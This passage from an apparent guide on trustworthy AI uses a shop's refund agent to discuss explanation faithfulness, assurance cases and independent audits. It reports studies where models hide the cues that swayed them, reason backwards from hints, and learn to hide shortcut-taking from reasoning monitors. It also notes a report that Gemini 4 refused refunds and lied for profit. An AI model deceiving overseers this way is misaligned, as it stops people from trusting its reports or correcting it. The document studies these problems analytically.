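The smallest change is often the most useful explanation for a customer, who can photograph the carton and try again. But "smallest" depends on what one counts. Reporting the damage three days sooner and having no earlier claim would also have brought this customer to 4 points, but neither is useful advice. A list of changes also doesn't help the clerk weigh facts outside the system. If the courier admits to dropping a whole vanload of parcels, the clerk can see from the points table that couriers' reports don't affect the score. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores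 how serious the current crime is.

### What the criteria contribute

Reliability makes an explanation useful beyond the case it describes. If the agent behaves consistently, a clerk who knows why it refused one claim for a cracked mirror can predict its decision on the next one. But if the agent pays the same claim in only four runs out of five, nobody can predict its decision on that claim correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, however good the explanation.

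Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a measurement. They asked 18 models for a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and for an explanation. Other models then predicted the decision on a similar case that differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

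(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a clerk predicts 80 per cent of the refund agent's decisions on similar claims without an explanation and 85 per cent with one. The explanation raises accuracy by 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the score is 25 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped predict its decisions more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

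The gains are modest, and between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The predictors were all AI models, so the study doesn't establish how much a human clerk would gain from the explanations.

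Safety limits provide reasons that anyone can check exactly. The customer can add up the points, get 2, and confirm that 2 is less than 4. A reason such as "The claim seemed suspicious" can't be checked this way. However, by doing the sum, the customer can confirm only that the code applied the limit properly. The refusal is still wrong if the carton in the photograph is actually crushed.

Transparency, which is part of trustworthiness, supplies the facts for the explanation. The customer needs to see the recorded delivery date, the number of earlier claims and how the system interpreted the photograph. A previous tenant at the same address may have made one of the earlier claims, and the customer is probably the only person who would notice.

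### Finding faults through explanations

Explanations also help the shop find the causes of errors, which a failure count doesn't show. Suppose customers appeal against 90 refusals in a month and the staff overturn 60 of them. For 45 of those 60, the system's stated reason for refusing was that the photograph showed no damage to the packaging. An engineer checks the claim form and finds that it asks for a picture of the goods but not of the packaging. Adding a line that asks for both would prevent most of these errors.

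In testing, explanations can show that the agent made the right decision for the wrong reason. If the agent refuses a fraudulent claim because it mistook a cracked mirror for an intact one, a test that checks only the result will pass the agent, and the same mistake will later cost an honest customer a refund.

Rudin describes such a fault in a medical system. Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network was using the word "portable" on x-ray images, which identifies the type of x-ray machine and is unrelated to what the image shows of the patient's body. A model like this can score well at one hospital and much worse at another with different equipment. Knowing which part of the image influenced the result would have been enough to find this fault, so even a crude explanation, such as a map of the influential parts, could have pointed to the corner with the word in it. Rudin thinks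 little of such maps because they don't show what the network does with those parts. In one of her examples, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

### Planting a cue

Written reasoning is the hardest kind of explanation to check. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates these steps in the same way as any other text, so they may not match the computation that produced the answer, even though they read like a record of it.

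*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for written reasoning to be faithful. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps and not on some unstated motive. The reasoning must include every important cause of the answer. It must also be sound by proper standards such as logic. This last condition is doubtful, because an accurate report of bad reasoning will itself contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason incorrectly and still report that reasoning faithfully, yet they call all four conditions necessary.

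The commonest test plants a cue and looks for it in the reasoning:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

The main experiment of this kind on reasoning models is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, one on general academic subjects and one on graduate-level science. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an explanation's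 length is not a sign of its completeness. When Chen and colleagues studied training that rewarded models for using the cues, the models came to use them more but acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Barez and colleagues recount an example in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4. When the researchers traced its internal computation, they found that the model had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

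Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge 10,276 cases in which a cue had changed the answer. The models' reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, with no clear relation to size, and rates also varied greatly with the kind of cue.

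| Cue | Cases in which it changed the answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

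The lowest figure is also the least certain. Each cue appeared in 5,976 runs. If the model switched to the cued answer by chance in 3 per cent of them, then in about 180 of the 650 cases in the top row, the cue had no influence for the model to acknowledge. If the reasoning in those cases did not mention the cue, the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 49 per cent.

The rates also depend on how acknowledgement is judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, against 39 per cent in the Anthropic experiment. Young attributes the gap to more explicit cues, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Another method, which searched for key phrases and used three other models to judge unclear cases, found that the professor's opinion was acknowledged in 97.3 per cent of cases instead of 53.9. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas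 Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's view. Presumably much of the reasoning mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the model's own conclusion.

For a shop, the most important result is that the models acknowledged the cue far less often in their final answers, which are normally all a customer sees, than in their reasoning. By a rough keyword count, they mentioned it in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time but in their final answers only 28.6 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

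### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a cue may only be incomplete. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and any readable summary has to omit some of them. For example, Barez and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by recalling roughly what such numbers add up to, but when asked how it got the answer, it describes carrying the one.

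To test their objection, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning from three small models that had failed the planted-cue test and applied other tests. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In another, they made the model unlearn a single step. By these measures, much of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning influenced the answer, in some models more than half of it. They also sampled the models repeatedly. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model had about a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50 per cent, and for cues in metadata or visual marks the extra attempts made little difference.

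The objection is right about the word "unfaithful", but it does little to help the shop. A clerk reads one explanation, not 16, and if that explanation omits a cue that decided the case, it misleads the clerk whether or not we call it unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing cue doesn't prove unfaithfulness, not that written reasoning is generally faithful.

Other tests don't need planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one in which researchers ask a model logically opposed questions and compare its answers. The shop could ask its agent in separate runs whether a carton is damaged and whether it is intact. If the agent answers yes both times, with a plausible reason for each, at least one of the reasons is a rationalisation. The paper reports that reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely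 faithful.

The difficulty of a task also affects how informative a model's reasoning is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Most refund claims are easy for a current model, so its reasoning about them may well be less informative.

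Developers can also examine the model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity. The probes predicted whether the model would use a planted cue before it had written any reasoning, and they did so as well as another language model that had read all the reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate internal activity into words at each step and train a classifier to find where the written reasoning departs from it. A shop that rents its model over the internet can't use either method, but it can ask whether the supplier does. It should also ask about more than one test, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training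 a model to improve on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on others.

### When training penalises the explanation

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

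If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked the words used in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the behaviour got worse.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The result also agrees with earlier work by Baker and colleagues, as described by Barez and colleagues. When Baker's team made a model's reward depend partly on a monitor that read its reasoning, the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning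 but kept using the harmful strategy.

The shop doesn't train its own model, but its engineers could make a similar mistake with the prompt. Suppose the agent's reasoning sometimes mentions that a customer lives in a district with many fraudulent claims. If the engineers instruct the agent never to mention districts, the district may still influence its decisions after the mentions stop. Removing the address from what the agent reads would work better. To check whether the district matters, the engineers can change only the address on 300 claims and see whether the decisions change.

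### Written reasoning as evidence

Staff can learn much more from an agent's written reasoning when it includes an admission of a problem than when it doesn't. If the agent writes that it refused a claim because of the customer's district, staff have a good reason to investigate, but the lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that the district played no part.

Suppose a clerk has left notes such as "probably lying" in some order records, and these notes cause 100 out of 1,000 refusals. If the agent acknowledges the note in 25 per cent of those cases, a reviewer who reads all 1,000 explanations will find 25 of the bad refusals. The other 75 will be among the 975 refusals whose explanations don't mention a note. When an explanation doesn't mention a note, the chance that a note caused the refusal is therefore 7.7 per cent, down from 10 per cent before reading it. If the agent acknowledged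 the note 90 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to 1.1 per cent.

The shop can estimate the rate for its own agent by adding a hostile note to 300 valid claims in a test system. Running the same claims twice without the note would show how many decisions change by chance. If the note turns 60 payments into refusals and the agent acknowledges the note in 24 of those, the rate is 40 per cent, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. The 60 wrong refusals are more urgent, because the shop can prevent them by hiding the notes from the agent.

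Reading the agent's stated reasons would be an especially poor safeguard if the agent had an incentive to misstate them. *IA caloteira* (Magalhães, 2026), published on the Brazilian technology site Canaltech, reports that Gemini 4 was caught refusing refunds and lying to make a profit.

Many researchers rely on written reasoning more heavily than this evidence allows. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and 21.7 per cent treated the reasoning as a faithful account and based their method or safety argument on it. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. Barez and colleagues consider written reasoning useful for communication and monitoring, but they ask anyone who presents it as an explanation to report a faithfulness test alongside it. For the refund agent, the message to the customer should come from the points table and the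 log, and staff should treat the written reasoning as a lead to investigate.

### Whether high-stakes systems must be understandable by design

Rudin goes further, arguing that organisations should stop trying to explain opaque models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives and instead use models that people can understand directly. She proposes banning the use of opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an understandable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require the organisation to report how well understandable models perform on the same task.

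Her case depends on the claim that a model can be understandable without being less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

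When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which revealed mistakes in the data that they could then correct.

The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were justified because they had evidence that it was effective. London argues that medicine should judge AI systems in the same way, by carefully testing their accuracy for a specific use. In a popular thought experiment that supports this view, a cancer patient must choose between a human surgeon who can explain everything and a robot that can explain nothing but has a lower death rate. Rudin and Joanna Radin reply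 in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that this is a false choice, because nobody has shown that the better robot has to be opaque.

Their reply is strong for courts and loan offices, where the data are mostly tables of meaningful facts, the kind of data Rudin's main claim is about. It is much weaker for language, because no short list of rules can read a customer's rambling complaint as well as a large language model can. Barez and colleagues support research into language models that are understandable by design, but report that current ones perform worse and that making up the loss would take models too large to be practical. Even then, a transparent model would not necessarily describe its own reasoning faithfully.

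Performance tests also have weaknesses. The x-ray network that relied on the word "portable" could have passed repeated tests on images from the same hospitals. Testers applying London's standard would find this fault only if they thought to use images from elsewhere, whereas anyone who inspected an understandable model would have seen it. Average performance also doesn't explain a particular decision to the person it affects. Even an agent that meets the shop's target makes some wrong decisions every month, and a customer affected by one can't contest it by citing the average.

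Some people defend secrecy because they think customers would exploit a model they understood. Rudin answers that a well-designed system gives people nothing to exploit, since the only way to improve their score should be to improve what it measures. This is true of credit scores, because paying off debts makes someone a safer borrower, but not of the mirror, because a fraudster who learns that damaged packaging earns 2 points can tear the box. The shop can therefore reasonably explain each refusal without publishing the whole table, although a determined fraudster could work out the table from enough refusals.

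The refund agent can combine a language model with a points table that anyone can check. The language model reads the message and the photograph, because no understandable substitute does this well enough, and its accuracy there has to be tested. The points table then makes the decision. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, the shop would compare this arrangement with letting the language model decide alone. If the points table led to 80 wrong decisions a month and the model alone to 60, the owner would have to decide whether being able to explain and correct every mistake justifies making 20 more. Her stronger proposal would not resolve this, because it applies only when the two perform equally well, and it does not specify how close counts as equal.

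## Judging trustworthiness from independent evidence

A customer can check one refusal by adding up the points. A company considering the same refund agent needs broader evidence, because it has to predict how the agent will handle thousands of future requests. Trustworthiness in the ISO/IEC sense requires a good record, stated expectations, and a way for outsiders to verify that the agent meets those expectations.

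Both conditions matter. If the shop never said how soon its staff would correct a wrongful refusal, a customer who waits six weeks can complain but has no standard to cite. If the shop promised to correct wrongful refusals within two days but doesn't record when it corrects them, nobody can tell how often it keeps that promise.

### Whether software can be trustworthy

Some philosophers object that "trustworthy AI" misuses the word "trustworthy". They draw on Annette Baier's distinction in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) between trusting people and merely relying on them. Trusting someone means depending on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock, but if he had slept in one day, he would only have disappointed them, not betrayed them. Shoppers who no longer trust strangers not to poison the food on the shelves can still rely on the strangers' fear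 of the security guards.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies the distinction to AI using three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone just means predicting that they will do what you need. AI can meet this standard, but Ryan calls it reliance rather than trust because the account ignores motives. A sexist employer who treats women well only for fear of legal sanctions is reliable in this sense, but his staff have no reason to trust him. The affective account requires good will, and today's AI feels nothing towards the people who count on it. The normative account requires someone who can take the blame, which software can't do.

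Ryan worries that, in practice, calling a system trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Air Canada tried something similar when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that nobody should need to trust an AI system. Engineers can find out how likely a system is to do its task, and logs and documented tests make it possible to hold people accountable for any damage. Bryson would make developers liable unless they can prove they took proper care. Bryson is too optimistic about measurement, since ordinary testing can't establish the rate of very rare failures such as data leaks. But developers can be held liable for such failures even if the rate is unknown.

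One reply to the objection is to keep the word but apply it to people and institutions. Ryan accepts this. For example, eBay's users rely on its website and can trust the company. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users. Fei Song's view, discussed by Kelp and Simion (2024) in *Trustworthy AI*, is that we can trust a whole network if its people are trustworthy and its machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when every part works well and everyone means well. Similarly, the shop's double refunds happened even though every part worked as specified.

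Kelp and Simion defend calling an AI system itself trustworthy. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it should work. They argue that AI systems have functions too, and are trustworthy to the extent that they are disposed to fulfil them. Critics reply that YouTube's recommender could then count as trustworthy while it spreads conspiracy theories, because its function is to keep people watching. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. That answer is consistent, but it shows that calling a system trustworthy means little without saying what it is trustworthy to do.

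Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define an AI model as trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. The contract need not be a legal document. A person's trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would reduce the trust. If customers trust the refund agent because its messages are polite, and would still trust it if its error rate doubled, their trust is unwarranted even if the agent handles refunds well.

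The contract definition is the most useful for a buyer because it specifies something to test. Given Ryan's objection, the contract should also name the person or company that has to put things right when the agent breaks it, so that nobody can blame the software. The two sides would then disagree mostly about vocabulary, since both would ask the shop for the same tests and logs.

### From a claim to an assurance case

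A contract sets out what a system must do, and an assurance case gives the reasons to believe the system will do it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use with respect to requirements such as safety or reliability. Railways, aircraft makers and nuclear plants have long written such cases about safety.

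*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three components of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent fails on at most 0.5 per cent of requests". Evidence establishes facts, such as seven failures in 3,400 test requests. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument is that the test requests were a random sample of last year's messages and that next month's messages will be similar. If a sales brochure gave the claim and the evidence but left out the argument, the reader would miss the assumption about next month.

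The shop can build its case in five steps:

1. Write a narrow main claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, the system's authority and the acceptable risk.
2. Divide it into smaller claims that somebody can check separately.
3. Attach evidence to each one, with its date, the version it came from and the reason it supports the claim.
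4. List the assumptions, and mark any that several claims share.
5. Look for reasons why each claim might be false, and record what would settle the matter.

Engineers call the reasons in the last step defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that "can safely fly in current wind conditions", unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. The paper proposes a standard card for each defeater that records who raised the doubt and how, which version it affects, how serious it is, what the engineers did about it, what risk remains and what should prompt another review. It also recommends keeping records of rejected doubts, because an auditor can learn as much from a bad reason for dismissing a doubt as from a good reason for accepting one. The proposal draws on 46 papers and two case studies. Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested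 whether reviewers who use the cards find more problems.

### A case for the refund agent

The shop's main claim might be that version 4 of the agent, with its named prompt, tools and refund policy, is acceptable for deciding 20,000 refund requests a month. The claim would cover only requests in English, for up to $50, about orders from the past 90 days. The limit is $50 because the agent's test covered no larger refunds. If the owner wants to claim $200, the cap proposed for furniture, the shop would first have to test refunds up to that amount. Until then it should keep the payment tool's cap at $50.

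| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: at most 0.5% of requests fail | Seven failures in 3,400 past requests, so an upper bound of 0.39% | Next month's requests may differ from last year's | 36 failures in a week, or an untested change to the model, prompt or policy |
| Safety: losses stay within the owner's limits | The payment tool's cap, which rejects an attempt to send $51 | Refunds for parcels that later arrive stay under the cap, and nobody has counted them | More than ten such refunds a month, or a loss above $50 on any order |
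| Trustworthiness: an outsider can verify any decision and who approved the rule behind it | The audit trail, with a fingerprint sent to the accountant every night | Refunds that a clerk sends through the bank's website leave no entry | A bank payment without an entry, or a chain that ends in the wrong fingerprint |

An honest reviewer would not yet accept the safety claim, because nobody has counted the refunds for parcels that later arrive. The shop can count them, or it can limit the claim to large payments and tell buyers that the loss from these refunds is unknown.

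All three claims also depend on the warehouse's order records being correct. If an order is wrongly marked "returned", the test counts a bad payment as a success, the cap lets it through and the audit trail preserves the mistake. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes. Someone who saw evidence for each claim might feel three times as confident, although one bad record could undermine all three.

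The shop might instead claim that the agent is no worse than the clerks it replaces. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers often argue this way, but that nobody formally certified many of the human or automated systems they use for comparison. To support this claim, the shop would have to give the clerks the same 3,400 requests. If the clerks failed on 2 per cent, the agent would be a clear improvement on poor service, but it may still not meet customers' expectations.

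### An expired test and a missing log

Pan and colleagues recommend a similar written argument for reliability, which should state what would make its evidence out of date. For example, the refund policy that went live on 3 November without a full retest could make earlier test results out of date. Suppose the seven failures in 3,400 requests came from an October test under the old policy, and the clerk's search on 12 November found 15 wrong refusals under the new one. The agent had handled about 6,000 requests in those nine days, so the new policy added about 0.25 percentage points to the failure rate. Adding this to the old upper bound of 0.39 per cent gives 0.64 per cent, which is above the target.

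The October report was still accurate, but it described a setup the shop no longer used. Even if the new policy had been harmless, the reliability claim would have lacked support until someone retested. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI system often can't prevent such changes, because another company may update the underlying model without notice. A shop in that position should ask its supplier to keep the model version unchanged. If the supplier refuses, the shop has to rely much more on its weekly counts.

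Missing records can also hide failures. Suppose the server loses five days of records from a 30-day month. The other 25 days contain about 16,700 requests and 70 failures, a rate of 0.42 per cent. If the missing days were typical, the month's total would be about 84 failures, within the limit of 100. But the server may have lost the records because it was overloaded, which may also have made the agent fail. The total would exceed the limit if 31 of the 3,300 unrecorded requests failed, a little over twice the normal rate. The shop therefore can't claim that it met its target that month.

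The missing days weaken the trustworthiness claim more, because it is false for those days. A customer who disputes a refusal from that week has no record to check, however well the agent behaved. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) tests for a related mistake. It degrades the evidence about an AI agent's decisions and measures overclaiming, which means drawing a conclusion that the remaining evidence can't support.

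### Who does the checking

An organization that writes the case for trusting its own AI system has an interest in the conclusion, so someone else should try to refute that case. Shneiderman's framework assigns this job to independent oversight, but the possible assessors differ greatly in what information they can access and what they stand to gain.

| Assessor | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
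| Internal reviewers | Every log, prompt and member of staff | Low, because they work for the owner who wants to launch |
| Paid auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, because the shop chooses and pays them |
| Certifiers | Written procedures, interviews and a sample of records | Moderate, because the shop pays but an accreditation body supervises them |
| Government institutes | Early access by agreement, or models that anyone can download | High towards the developer, though governments favour their own industries |
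| Insurers | Test results, application forms and past claims | High for losses they cover, because their own money is at risk |

Internal reviewers have the best access but can still overlook a great deal. Anthropic's first cybersecurity review in 2026 missed transcripts that the company found only while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. The request was useful even before METR had assessed any of the material, because it gave Anthropic a reason to look again.

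New York City's law on automated hiring shows that enforcement matters a great deal when the assessors are paid auditors. The law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

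Government institutes mostly study the most capable models. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran downloaded copies on its own servers, so it didn't need DeepSeek's permission. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The centre had no commercial tie to DeepSeek, but it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business, so it helps if researchers elsewhere can repeat the tests. Government institutes are unlikely to examine a shop's refund agent, but their results could help the shop choose a model.

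Insurers express their judgement in the premiums they charge. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. An insurer that charged the shop $600 a year to cover a $50,000 payment would lose money if it had to pay more than about once every 83 years. Such a premium implies a more definite opinion than most auditors give. But an insurer pays nothing when a customer gives up after a wrongful refusal, so a low premium doesn't show that the agent treats customers fairly.

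### What certificates and CE marks cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certifier checks that the organisation assesses risks, assigns people to deal with them, audits itself and corrects problems. The certificate applies to the part of the organisation named in its scope.

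The certificate doesn't establish a failure rate for any product. The shop could decide to tolerate 1,000 wrong decisions a month, write this down, review it every quarter and still pass. A certificate is better evidence about what happens after a failure, since a certified company should have someone whose job is to investigate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in 2026 doesn't prove the certifier wrong, because the certificate doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. A buyer should read the certificate's scope and date, and also ask for test results.

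Before a provider can sell a high-risk system, the EU's AI Act requires it to complete a conformity assessment of the system, sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and attach the CE mark. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this assessment itself. Biometric systems are the main exception on that list. They need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing assessment for those products, which often involves a notified body.

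The CE mark on a hiring system will usually mean that the provider has checked its own work and accepted legal responsibility for the result. The mark has some value as evidence because a false declaration can lead to a fine, but it does not prove that anyone outside the provider tested the system.

If a provider follows one of the supporting standards, known as harmonised standards, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. At that time, the two bodies aimed to have the main standards ready by late 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing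 to postpone the high-risk rules, which now start to apply in December 2027. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not give the legal presumption that a harmonised standard does.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which covers the most advanced models. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting testing by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

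Under these conditions, a developer that never admits an outside evaluator could argue that it has kept its promise. The text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, which models need testing or how much access an evaluator should get. A firmer passage commits the signatories to strict compliance with standards set or recognised by national authorities, together with independent third-party evaluation. The strength of that commitment depends on what each authority requires. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

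The list of signatories differs between versions of the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and describes the declaration as open to further endorsements. The Dutch page lists nine states, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies; it omits Sakana AI. The Dutch page and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian page doesn't.

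The declaration gives the shop no rights, but if the agent runs on a signatory's model, it is a reason for the shop's supplier to ask which outsiders have tested that model and where they published the results.

### How independent checks fail

An auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be rehired. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment with factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some measurements repeated. These auditors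 were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and a pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about software. But the same remedy could work for software. Ten shops that use the same refund agent could pay into a common fund, choose an auditor at random from a list and have a second auditor repeat a tenth of the tests. That would probably cost each shop less than hiring its own auditor.

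Companies can also satisfy a checklist without achieving its purpose. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that under such systems people watch "the boxes and not the patient". The shop could truthfully tick a box for having an audit trail even if nobody had ever opened it. In a better audit, the auditor could pick three refunds from last month and ask the staff to show, within an hour, why the agent paid them and who approved the policy. Staff who had never used the trail would probably fail this test.

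O'Neill also observes that public trust, as polls measure it, fell over the same decades in which Britain and other countries strengthened accountability. This doesn't prove that audits reduce trust, since much else happened in those decades, including scandals. She attributes part of the decline to audits often producing evidence that non-experts can't understand, which leaves people with no better basis for deciding whom to trust. The shop's customers don't need the whole assurance case, but they could use a sentence stating that an outside auditor checked 3,400 decisions in October and found seven wrong.

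Even a good audit is of little use to outsiders if the result stays secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because published test questions lose their value and a list of security flaws helps attackers. The Paris Call promises to publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format, but it doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive, and a developer may be tempted to label anything embarrassing as sensitive. An auditor can at least publish the version tested, the date, the number of cases, the pass mark, the result and who paid for the audit, since none of these would help a fraudster.

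A buyer also needs to know whether the auditor would have failed a bad agent. Suppose 80 per cent of the refund agents on the market are good enough, and an auditor passes 95 per cent of the good ones. If the auditor also passes 60 per cent of the bad ones, an agent that has passed has an 86 per cent chance of being good, only slightly better than the 80 per cent chance for one picked at random. If the auditor passes only 10 per cent of the bad ones, the chance is 97 per cent.

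The shop can test the auditor by adapting Jacovi and colleagues' idea of making a model worse to see whether people's trust in it falls. Engineers damage one of two copies of the agent, for example by making it pay before it looks up the order, and the shop asks the auditor to examine both without mentioning the damage. If both copies pass, the auditor's approval is very weak evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

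## Helping users decide when to rely on the system

A clerk who reviews the refund agent's work has to judge one request at a time, while an auditor's approval covers thousands of decisions. Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system may get good results, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats this as mere compliance, because the person isn't telling right output from wrong.

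### How a reviewer can lower accuracy

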